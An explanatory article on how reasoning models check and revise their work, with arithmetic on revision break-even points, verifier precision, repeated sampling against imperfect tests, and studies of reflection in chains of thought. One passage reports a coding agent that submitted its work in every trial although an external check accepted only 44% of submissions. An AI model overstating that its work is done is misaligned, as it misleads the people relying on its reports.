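# Self-verification in reasoning models and the fall in success on unfamiliar code

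## How a language model reasons, checks its work and tries again

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Companies offer these models as chat assistants and, increasingly, as tools for writing code. A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long working before it answers, in which it often tests its result, finds errors and tries something else. Anyone who relies on the output needs to know when checking and retrying improves a result, and when it leaves an error in place or spoils a correct answer. They also need to know how far success falls when a programming task differs from the code in the training data.

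### From chain of thought to reasoning models

A *chain of thought* is the intermediate reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) introduced the term. In that work, researchers put a few worked examples into the prompt, and a sufficiently large model continued in the same form. Writing out the steps helps partly because each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next one. A subtotal written down early is therefore available later, and a problem with more steps gets more computation.

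These early chains moved straight from one step to the next. According to the survey *Towards Reasoning Era* (2025), a short chain like this cannot correct its own logic, whereas a long one also goes back over earlier steps and tries other routes. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain before answering. OpenAI announced an early and influential one, o1, in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics exam for strong high-school students, with one attempt at each, against 12% for the company's chat model GPT-4o. OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning, which taught the model to correct mistakes and to change approach when one was failing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training of its current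 models in much the same terms.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives more detail. For a first version, R1-Zero, the company skipped the usual stage of training on human-written demonstrations. It sampled 16 responses to each question and scored them by rule, according to whether the final answer matched the known one or the code passed a set of test cases. A further reward covered the format. The training algorithm then subtracted the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses are right and only correctness counts, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes text like the right responses more probable and text like the wrong ones less probable.

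Nobody scored the reasoning itself during training. But as accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the model's responses grew longer and it began to re-examine its steps. At one point its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering. Checking probably spread because, on the training problems, responses that included it ended more often in a right answer. Rewarding right answers does not guarantee that any particular check is sound, or that the behaviour carries over to other kinds of problems.

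Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* contrasts reasoning models with models that answer in a single pass, which have no scratch work and no chance to change approach halfway. That comparison is now partly historical, because users cannot switch off reasoning on several of Anthropic's newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Users also cannot read the reasoning in full, since Anthropic returns a summary or nothing and OpenAI has withheld the raw chains of thought since o1. Outsiders who want to watch a model check its work therefore need one that exposes its chain of thought.

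### One small task and four acts

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list, or `None` if the list has fewer than two distinct values. A plausible first draft sorts the list and takes the last element but one:

```python
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]
```

On the list [1, 2, 3] this returns 2, which is right, and a model that tries only that list will stop there. On [3, 5, 5] it returns 5, and the right answer is 3. Noticing the mismatch is *detecting* the error, which requires no idea of the cause. *Locating* it means tracing the failure to `sorted(xs)`, which keeps duplicates, so that the last element but one is the second 5. *Repairing* it means changing that part and leaving the rest alone:

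```python
def second_largest(xs):
    values = sorted(set(xs))
    return values[-2] if len(values) > 1 else None
```

The condition in the last line prevents a crash when removing duplicates leaves only one value, as it does with [4, 4]. Without the condition, the program would crash when reading the second-to-last element.

The model could also have *started afresh*, dropping the sort and going through the list once while keeping track of the largest and second-largest values. To do this, it doesn't need to know where the first draft went wrong, or even that it went wrong if it tries again every time. But the new draft can fail too. A one-pass version that doesn't skip values equal to the current largest will again return 5 for [3, 5, 5].

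A model can be good at one of these acts and bad at another, though people often call them all "self-correction". Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 chains of thought written by Google's PaLM 2 and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. A chain with a mistake can still end in a correct answer. In one, the model drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of sorting four words, but its final answer lists all four in the right order. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in about 53% of cases. When the researchers supplied the mistake's true location, performance rose on all five kinds of task.

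A model that recognises more of its errors also doesn't necessarily fix more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 grade-school mathematics problems each and returned to the ones they got wrong. GPT-3.5 recognised 137 of its 168 wrong solutions as wrong but fixed only 45 when asked to verify and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 15 of 148 and fixed 43. It fixed nearly three times as many errors as it recognised, probably because it was solving the problems again rather than repairing its first solutions, as Li suggests.

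Li also passed each model its own guess at where the error lay. Successes fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Haiku. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat went from 5 fixes to 8 out of 30, which is too few to show much either way. Together with the result of Tyen and colleagues, this suggests that telling a model where the error is helps if the location is correct but misleads it if the location is a bad guess. These models are weak by the standards of late 2026, so their success rates are little evidence of how current systems perform. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that models located errors more reliably when the chain of reasoning consisted of discrete, complete steps.

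### Where the verdict comes from

Checking a draft requires a source of feedback on whether it is right or wrong. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), whose title states its finding about models of that time, treats the source of this feedback as a key distinction. For `second_largest`, the feedback could come from four sources.

The model may reach the verdict within the same chain of thought, working through [3, 5, 5] in text before it commits to an answer. This is one form of *self-verification*, in which a model judges whether its own solution or reasoning step is correct. The model can see its draft and all the reasoning behind it, which helps it find mistakes but can also let a misreading persist. If the model began by taking "second-largest" to mean the second-to-last item in sorted order, it will accept 5 as the right answer for [3, 5, 5].

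Someone may instead send the finished answer back to the same model with a second prompt, such as Li's "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors." The model then has the completed solution to read, perhaps without the false starts that led to it, but gets no new information from outside itself. This kind of revision is called *intrinsic self-correction*.

A different model can judge the solution, and its different training will hopefully give it different blind spots. The usual terms are *solver* for whatever produces the solution and *verifier* for whatever accepts or rejects it. A verifier that reads the code without running it is still predicting what the code would do.

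Running the code produces *external feedback*: the Python interpreter returns 5 for [3, 5, 5] whatever any model expected. Error messages and the results of proof checkers are also external feedback. But running the code tests only the inputs it is given, and somebody has to know that the answer should have been 3. If the model writes its own tests, that expected value is again the model's own judgement.

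Some early studies of self-correction used the known correct answer to give the model feedback. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, class such set-ups as unrealistic, because someone who already has the answer doesn't need the model to find it. In ordinary use, the model stops when it judges that the work is done, and that judgement can be poor. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, examines 1,750 runs by coding agents (models that edit files and run commands over many steps) and reports that one of the four models submitted its work in every trial, while an external check accepted 44% of those submissions.

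### How coding benchmarks score a solution

Code benchmarks test a model's programs by running them. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems that each give the model a function's name, its arguments and a description of what it should do. They ran each program against unit tests because comparing its text with a reference solution would not work. Many different programs do the same job, and both drafts of `second_largest` would look much alike in a text comparison. The unit tests are *hidden tests*, which decide the score and whose contents the model cannot see.

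A hidden test suite is also a verifier, and it can accept wrong programs. The first draft above would pass a suite that contained only [1, 2, 3]. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A later version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 more per problem, which substantially reduces the number of wrong solutions that pass, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

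Since a model picks its tokens partly at random, two attempts at one problem can differ, and the score depends on how many attempts count. *Pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled solutions is correct; *pass@1* is the ordinary success rate with a single attempt. Drawing exactly k samples gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

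$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and then average over the problems. The fraction is the proportion of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct one. Take a case from the textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), in which 50 of 200 samples pass. Pass@1 is 0.25, and pass@10 comes to about 0.95. (The book gives 0.94, which is what one gets from the shortcut 1 − 0.75¹⁰, a formula that Chen and colleagues warn is biased.)

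Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the result of letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k samples, so a user without those tests may not get a working program even when pass@k is high. Their model Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample, and for 77.5% at least one of 100 samples was correct. When they chose a single sample without running the tests, by taking the one to which the model assigned the highest average log-probability per token, they solved 44.5%. For another 33% of the problems, the samples included a correct program that this method did not select. Pass@k also differs from retrying after a check because its k samples are independent, whereas a second draft can use what went wrong in the first.

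### Code outside the training distribution

Codex learned from 54 million public repositories on GitHub, the site where programmers publish their code. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because those repositories already contained solutions to many existing problems, and a model can reproduce code from its training data. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) defines test data as *in-distribution* if the process that generates it is indistinguishable from the one that generated the training data, and as *out-of-distribution* otherwise. An *out-of-distribution task* is therefore one unlike those in the training data.

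The definition is easy to apply to a small model whose training set is known. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch only on children's stories with essentially no typing errors, so a misspelt word is out-of-distribution for that model. The definition is far harder to apply to a model trained on much of the public internet, because parts of any test may have been in the training data. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) raises this difficulty for pretrained models in general.

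Companies seldom disclose enough about their training data to show whether it includes a particular program. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades developers on disclosure, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions only "diverse datasets". OpenAI also publishes a summary of the types and quantities of its training data under the EU's AI Act, but readers can't search it for a particular program.

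Researchers therefore rely on public counts. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) counted GitHub repositories by topic tag and found 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare. The last two languages were designed to be odd or hard rather than useful. Sharma and Chopra argue that tags undercount every language equally, so the ratios hold. That is doubtful in detail, because a repository tagged "brainfuck" may contain an interpreter written in C and no Brainfuck programs. But the gaps are about 340-fold and 60,000-fold, so even with considerable error, a model was very likely trained on far less Shakespeare code than Python. The counts don't show that it was trained on none, or that rarity alone makes a language hard for it.

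Unfamiliarity with a programming language affects how well a model checks code as well as how well it writes it. To check a program by reading it, a model has to predict what the program will do, using the same knowledge of the language it used to write it. For example, a Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution moves across it in changing directions. A model writing `second_largest` with the rule for turning at a branch reversed may lay out the grid wrongly, then trace its draft by the same wrong rule and arrive at the expected answer. Sharma and Chopra found that adding a second model as a critic brought no measurable gain over the interpreter's output alone, and they suggest that a critic without knowledge of the language adds noise. However, success rates in that experiment were so low that a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Running the program would expose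 the wrong turn in any language, but to find and fix the fault from an error message or wrong output, the model would still need to know how Befunge-98 works.

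## What checking and retrying can gain

When a model revises its answers, it corrects some wrong ones but also makes some right ones wrong. A verifier that filters answers lets some wrong ones through. Final accuracy depends on a few rates, and simple arithmetic with them explains much of what experiments on checking and retrying have found.

### The break-even point for a revision

Take a model that answers a set of questions and then revises every answer once. Let A be its initial accuracy, the share of first answers that are right. A *recovery* is a revision that turns a wrong answer right, and a *harmful flip* is one that turns a right answer wrong. The recovery rate R is the share of wrong first answers that recover, and the harm rate H is the share of right first answers that flip. Recoveries add (1 − A)R to the accuracy and harmful flips take away AH, so the change is

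$$\Delta = (1-A)R - AH$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) uses this identity to analyse revision, and *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) derives an equivalent one.

Revision helps only if the recovery rate divided by the harm rate, R/H, is greater than A/(1 − A), the number of right first answers for each wrong one. At A = 50%, R just has to exceed H. At A = 95%, there are 19 right first answers for each wrong one, so a harm rate of only 1% requires a recovery rate above 19%. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) points out that no recovery rate at this accuracy can make up for a harm rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because R can't exceed 100%.

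Yang and colleagues report that revising answers lowered one model's accuracy and raised another's on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. GPT-4 Turbo began at 93.6%. On revision it fixed 23.9% of its wrong answers and broke 3.2% of its right ones, so its accuracy fell to 92.1%. To break even, it would have needed to fix about 47% of its wrong answers. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a much weaker model, began at 71.0%. It broke 8.3% of its right answers but fixed 44.9% of its wrong ones, so its accuracy rose to 78.1%.

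It is hard to raise the recovery rate R without also raising the harm rate H. In that experiment, the revision prompt for Llama3-8B-Instruct just asked the question again. A prompt that urged the model to look for errors raised R by 3 points and H by 14. By the identity, accuracy is then about 69%, lower than before any revision.

Material from another model can change both rates a lot. *Correction and Corruption* describes an experiment in which Llama 3.2 retried 500 problems after reading a Mistral model's worked solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. The Mistral model's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was given Llama's solutions.

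If R and H stay constant from round to round, repeated revision moves the probability of a right answer towards the break-even point, R/(R + H), where recoveries and harmful flips balance. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives this limit. With R = 30% and H = 3% it is about 91%, so a model that starts at 70% climbs towards 91% and one that starts at 95% falls towards it. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, because a model that has kept its answer through two revisions will probably keep it through a third.

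### Sampling until a verifier accepts

When a verifier rejects a solution, the solver can try again. Let p be the solver's accuracy on a single try. The *true positive rate* T is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the *false positive rate* F is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Of all the solver's drafts, a fraction pT are correct and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)F are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are correct, known as the verifier's *precision*, is therefore

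$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}$$

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines *verifier gain* as this precision minus p, the accuracy without a verifier. The table shows this gain for a verifier with T = 90% and F = 30%.

| Solver accuracy p | Correct and accepted, per 1,000 drafts | Wrong and accepted, per 1,000 drafts | Accepted solutions that are correct | Verifier gain | Average tries until acceptance |
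|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 60 | 92% | 12 points | 1.3 |
| 37% | 333 | 189 | 64% | 27 points | 1.9 |
| 5% | 45 | 285 | 14% | 9 points | 3.0 |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows, yet an accepted solution is very likely right in the first and very likely wrong in the last. The difference comes from the starting odds that a solution is correct, which acceptance multiplies by T/F, or 3 here. At p = 80%, the odds rise from 4:1 to 12:1, but at p = 5% they rise only from 1:19 to 3:19. For 90% of accepted solutions to be correct at p = 5%, T/F would have to be 171. With T at 90%, the verifier could accept only about one in 190 wrong solutions.

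The last column comes from *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the average number of tries is 1/(pT + (1 − p)F). At p = 5%, a perfect verifier would on average take 20 tries to find a correct solution. The flawed one stops after an average of three, usually with a wrong solution, so a quick acceptance on a hard task is no reason for confidence.

T and F, held fixed so far, also vary in practice. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions and found that T falls as problems get harder. The judging model often works out its own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer is more often wrong, so it rejects more correct solutions. F showed no consistent trend with difficulty but depended on which model wrote the solution. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics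 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak solvers contradict themselves or make other visible errors, whereas strong solvers' mistakes tend to occur in consistent arguments. Hard tasks therefore lower both T/F and p.

### What another try adds

Retrying raises the chance that the verifier accepts something. It doesn't make what it accepts any more likely to be correct, because each new draft has the same p and faces the same T and F. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of ending with a correct accepted solution after at most N tries at one task:

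$$S_N = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right)$$

Here a = pT is the probability that a try is correct and accepted, and s = pT + (1 − p)F is the probability that it is accepted at all. The part in brackets approaches 1 as N grows. The fraction a/s is the precision, which does not depend on N. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes the same observation for the special case T = 100%, in a study of how to select training data.

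In the 5% row of the table, one try yields a correct solution 4.5% of the time, a wrong one 28.5% of the time, and none 67% of the time. After ten tries, the figures are about 13%, 85% and 2%. The extra tries mostly replace "no solution found" with a wrong solution that has passed a check. That leaves users worse off if they would have looked at the problem again after a failure.

With only one try, a verifier can't add correct solutions, since S₁ = pT is at most p. Iyengar found this with a coding agent on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. The agent resolved 32.5% of the issues with one attempt each, but 25.1% when a language model first discarded the patches it judged unlikely to work. The verifier had discarded correct patches, and the agent had no second attempt to replace them.

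If a verifier scores each solution, requiring a higher score lowers both T and F. This raises the share of accepted solutions that are correct as long as F falls proportionally faster than T, but it also means more tries per acceptance. Dorner and colleagues prove that a verifier's performance at lenient thresholds generally doesn't reveal how it will perform at strict ones. They show two verifiers that perform alike on one GSM8K question with few tries but differently with more. A short trial with a lenient check is therefore poor evidence of how a long run with a strict check will go.

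### A perfect verifier and tries that fail together

If the verifier accepts every correct solution and no wrong ones, retrying can fail only by never producing a correct solution. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, so k independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and the chance of success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

If each try has a probability p = 2% of succeeding, at least one of five tries succeeds about 9.6% of the time, and it takes 35 tries for that chance to exceed 50%. These probabilities are pass@k for a single problem whose p is known.

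The formula assumes that p is the same on every try and that one failure doesn't make the next more likely. Both assumptions hold for a single problem when the model starts from the same prompt each time and doesn't see its earlier drafts. They don't hold across a whole benchmark, where problems differ in difficulty and a failure suggests that the problem is hard. In Iyengar's example from MATH, a set of competition problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct succeeds 27% of the time on average but almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. If every problem had p = 27%, ten tries would solve 96% of them, but the measured rates for the individual problems imply 61%.

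On each problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that if enough problems have p close to zero, the average success rate over the benchmark approaches 100% only as a power of k. This is far slower, because those problems are all that remain after the easier ones are solved.

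Although the model picks its tokens partly at random, p can be near zero because every draft draws on the same knowledge. Sampling varies only the wording and the route. A model that has learned the Befunge-98 branch rule backwards will write it backwards in nearly every draft. Adding a different model also helps less than one might hope. The rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-7B solve each MATH problem correlate at 0.80, and Iyengar reports that mixing the two gained 1.6 points, where independent failures would have given 5. Of the 500 issues in SWE-Bench Verified, 26 were not solved by any of the 175 submitted systems that Iyengar examined.

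Repeated sampling can overstate how many problems a model is unable to solve. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, sampled the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct 64 times on each of 200 hard mathematics problems, and it failed every try on 33% of them. Its average success rate was 16% per try, so almost none would have gone unsolved if all the problems had been equally hard. But a problem that the model solves on 2% of tries still has a 27% chance of going unsolved in 64, so some of that third were probably difficult for the model rather than impossible.

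Bae mainly studies how to divide a fixed number of tries among problems. If p is the chance that a single try succeeds, the chance that try k + 1 is the first to succeed is p(1 − p)ᵏ. For the fifth try, this is 8% on a problem with p = 20%, under 2% at p = 2%, and about 0.01% at p = 90%. Extra tries therefore help most on problems of medium difficulty. Many published methods give the hardest problems the most tries. In Bae's tests on problem sets that the models mostly failed, such methods achieved at most 13% of the improvement possible with the best division.

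### Resampling code against imperfect tests

In late 2024, some people hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by generating programs until one passed the tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, using HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python tasks. They used each benchmark's original unit tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to judge whether programs were correct. On HumanEval, they sampled at least 200 programs per task from each model.

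Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. As the precision formula implies, this share limits the accuracy that extra samples can achieve, and for several models that limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy with one try. The effect came mainly from a subset of tasks whose original tests were poor.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many tries are worthwhile if a wrong program does damage. They counted a correct program as +1, a wrong one that passes as a loss, and no program as 0. When the loss was 4, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even if computing was free. At high enough losses, it was best not to try at all. This follows from the precision, because with a loss of 4, accepting a program raises the expected score only if the program is more than 80% likely to be correct.

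Retrying leaves the precision unchanged on any one task, but in one of their results, which covered many tasks, the share of accepted programs that were wrong rose with the number of tries. This happened because the easy tasks were solved first, which left a larger share of hard ones for later tries. Their simplified model shows how strong the effect can be. With values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (p = 87%) and 42% are hard (p = 13%), and the tests have T = 100% and F = 25%. The share of accepted programs that are correct then falls from 84% on the first try to 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

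The same example shows that verifier gain can overstate the real improvement when the tasks are mixed. The solver's accuracy is 56%, and a single round of checking gives a verifier gain of 28 points. But if the solver keeps trying until every task has an accepted program, 72% of those programs are correct, a gain of only 16 points. Lu and colleagues did find that verifier gain tracked the real improvement across 144 solver–verifier pairs, more closely with ten tries than with three. It is safer to use it to rank pairs than to predict how much one pair will gain.

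These experiments used models that are now old and a benchmark with thin tests, so the particular ceilings are of historical interest. Iyengar repeated the analysis with 17 models on HumanEval+ and measured F itself, the share of wrong programs that pass the original tests. F rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues report a different quantity, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which can fall while F rises. If a weak solver is right 10% of the time and has an F of 1.5%, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong solver is right 90% of the time and has an F of 31%, the share is about 3%. The strong solver writes fewer wrong programs, but each is much more likely to pass the tests, so an F measured on an old model is likely to be too low for its successor.

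Even with a small false positive rate F, the chance of accepting a wrong solution grows over many tries. If F is 5% and the model cannot solve a problem, there is a 56% chance that a wrong solution will be accepted within 16 tries. In Bae's simulations, the same rate was enough to remove most of the unsolvable problems from the pool because wrong answers to them had been accepted.

Adding verifiers helps only if it raises T/F. Iyengar compared a single verdict from a language model with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge picked at random out of eight. On 500 problems from MATH, the majority accepted slightly more correct answers (95.5% instead of 93.1%) but also more wrong ones (53.4% instead of 50.7%), so T/F fell a little. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so more votes did not correct these mistakes. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level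 science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. The majority accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than the single verdict did, and with 64 candidate answers per question it raised the success rate by 4.8 points.

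## Checking within a single chain of thought

When a reasoning model writes "wait, let me check", it may test a result it has already written down or change its approach. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first a *recheck* and the second a *rethink*. In a recheck, the model may recompute a step, test the result against a condition in the problem, or try a particular case.

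Recomputing a result, testing it against a condition and rethinking the approach can catch very different errors. For example, a faulty draft of `second_largest` sorts the list and returns the second-to-last element. If the model recomputes the result for [3, 5, 5], it sorts the list again and gets the same wrong answer, 5. If it tests whether the result is smaller than the largest value, it finds that 5 fails. If it rethinks the approach and replaces the sort with a single pass, it may remove the error without identifying it. All three checks can begin with "wait", so counting such words is a poor measure of how often the model finds errors.

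### After the first answer

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often this kind of checking changes an answer. They studied *reflection*, the reasoning a model does after it has reached a candidate answer. They collected 3,427 outputs from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of math problems. The models had between 7 billion and 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some were trained with reinforcement learning, and others by *distillation*, which means learning from a stronger model's outputs.

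Kang and colleagues split each chain of thought at its line breaks to find the candidate answers. Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then marked every line that gave the requested quantity or left only a trivial last step. Marking the lines requires understanding what the problem asks for but not solving it. Human raters checked 426 extracted candidates from 100 outputs and judged 94% of them correct. A rule-based program compared each candidate with the known answer.

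Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Reflection used between 16.8% and 47.8% of each model's tokens, and it made the final answers only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than the first ones.

The 2% understates how often reflection fixes a wrong answer, because it counts the many reflections that start from a right answer and have nothing to correct. If 80% of reflections start from a right answer, then 2% of all reflections is 10% of those that start from a wrong one. An output also contains several reflections, since the 100 outputs in the human check had about four candidates each.

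Whether a gain of 1.4 to 3.5 points is small depends on how many errors there were to begin with. Kang and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B with a small detector that ended the reasoning as soon as a candidate answer appeared:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy when stopped at the first answer | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 82.1% | 77.9% | 28.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 70.8% | 65.0% | 23.2% |
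| AMC | 93.0% | 90.0% | 36.5% |
| MATH500 | 97.4% | 94.4% | 49.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 80.2% | 76.9% | 28.4% |
| Average | 84.7% | 80.9% | 29.9% |

On MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, stopping early saved half the tokens but more than doubled the share of wrong answers, from 2.6% to 5.6%. Across all five benchmarks, wrong answers rose by about a quarter. Some of this accuracy loss may come from the detector, which can mistake an intermediate result for an answer. Even so, a user who cares more about avoiding errors than saving tokens has good reason to let the model continue. Kang and colleagues then added a classifier that predicted from the question alone whether reflection was likely to help, and let the model reach a third candidate answer when it was. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

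Models trained on long, repetitive chains do better, which is odd if reflection corrects so little. To investigate, Kang and colleagues *fine-tuned* two ordinary chat models, meaning they trained them further on selected examples. They took chains in which the correct answer appeared as a candidate more than six times, and cut each one after its first candidate answer, its second, and so on up to the sixth. The model that had written the chain then produced a final answer from each cut. This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. Chains cut later are longer, so the set cut at the sixth candidate covered 3,405 problems, compared with 6,754 for the set cut at the first.

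Averaged over the two models, those trained on the chains with six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the chains with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and reflection for 0.3, although the models wrote 5,636 more tokens of reflection per output. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer chains show several ways to solve the same problem, which helps the model on its first attempt, but their experiment doesn't test this directly. The chains were also poorly suited to teaching correction, because they had been selected for repeating the right answer.

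Kang and colleagues addressed that objection in a second experiment. For each of 6,000 problems, they had one chain in which a reflection corrected a wrong answer and one in which every reflection confirmed a right answer. They varied the share of corrective chains in the training set from 0% to 100%. Each model's accuracy varied by no more than 1.7 points, and the chance that a right candidate answer followed a wrong one stayed between 3.6% and 5.9%, with no upward trend. Reinforcement learning also added little to the gain from reflection, which grew by only 0.3 and 0.1 points in two models that they compared before and after it, while first-answer accuracy rose by 4.6 and 7.7 points.

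This work has an important limit: it counts as reflection only what follows a first complete answer. If a model notices a sign error halfway through, fixes it and then reaches the right answer, this counts as a correct first try with no reflection. Better first answers may therefore come partly from better checking along the way. This matters most on hard problems such as those in the AIME, where the first candidate answer tends to come later in the chain.

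### Checks on the way to an answer

Long and colleagues studied these earlier checks by having GPT-5 label each step in chains by four models on four mathematics benchmarks. Steps in which the model explicitly examined or reconsidered its own reasoning often made up a third or more of the total. For Qwen3-8B, 40–58% of those steps were rechecks, and about 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed what the model had already written.

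Long and colleagues conclude that models check too much. But if the remaining 5–15% of rechecks found real errors, a chain with 20 rechecks would contain one to three corrections, any of which could determine the final answer. The labels also depend on how GPT-5 interpreted the text.

Their better evidence of waste comes from an experiment that suppressed some rechecks. They stored the same model's past rechecks, labelled by whether each had found an error. When a classifier detected a new recheck starting, the system looked up similar past cases. If most of them had been unnecessary, it inserted a short remark telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. A lot of checking is therefore predictably useless, at least on mathematics problems that resemble earlier ones.

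Both studies found more checking on easier problems. In Kang and colleagues' data, models reflected more on MATH500 than on the AIME, and Long and colleagues also found the highest share of self-examining steps on MATH500. So a long series of checks is not a sign that the problem was hard or that the model was suitably careful.

Checking within a chain of thought is not a sign that the answer is right. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 chains per question from each of ten reasoning models. They compared chains for the same question, so differences in difficulty could not explain the result. For most models, chains in which a larger share of the text reviewed earlier work were less often correct. The exception was Claude 3.7 on mathematics. Reviewing may not cause the errors, because a chain that is going badly gives the model more to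 review.

The share of steps in abandoned branches predicted correctness better than chain length or the amount of review. When Feng and colleagues sampled 64 chains per problem and picked the one with the smallest share of abandoned steps, accuracy on AIME 2025 improved by up to 10%. They also substantially raised accuracy by deleting abandoned branches from incorrect chains, which is more direct evidence that these branches cause errors. An abandoned branch stays in the model's context, so it can keep influencing the reasoning after the model has turned back.

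### Why models keep going, and what later solutions are worth

A model often keeps checking after reaching the right answer. In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2025) trace some of this checking to a guess the model forms from the question alone. To observe the guess, they made the model answer without reasoning, 64 times per question, and measured how far these answers were from the one it reached by reasoning. Across three tasks and three models, chains were 21–43% longer for the half of the questions with the larger gap. The first complete solution was about the same length regardless of the gap, so the extra length was probably not due to harder questions.

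To test for a causal effect, Dang and colleagues removed the question from the prompt once the model reached its first answer. The reasoning after that point became 31–53% shorter. Accuracy fell slightly on letter-counting tasks and rose on the AIME, though the 2024 rise, from 63.3% to 66.7%, is one problem out of 30. Removing the question also prevents the model from legitimately checking its answer against the question, so the test can't isolate the effect of the guess.

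In a cleaner experiment, Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on statements of a wrong answer to a letter-counting question. Its reasoning on that question was then 28% longer than after training on unrelated wrong statements. Training on statements of the right answer made the reasoning 31% shorter than in the matching comparison. A model may therefore write "wait" because its result conflicts with the answer it would have given without reasoning, even if that answer is less likely to be right. On the 2024 AIME, for example, DeepSeek-R1 was right 3.3% of the time when it answered directly and 76.7% of the time when it reasoned first.

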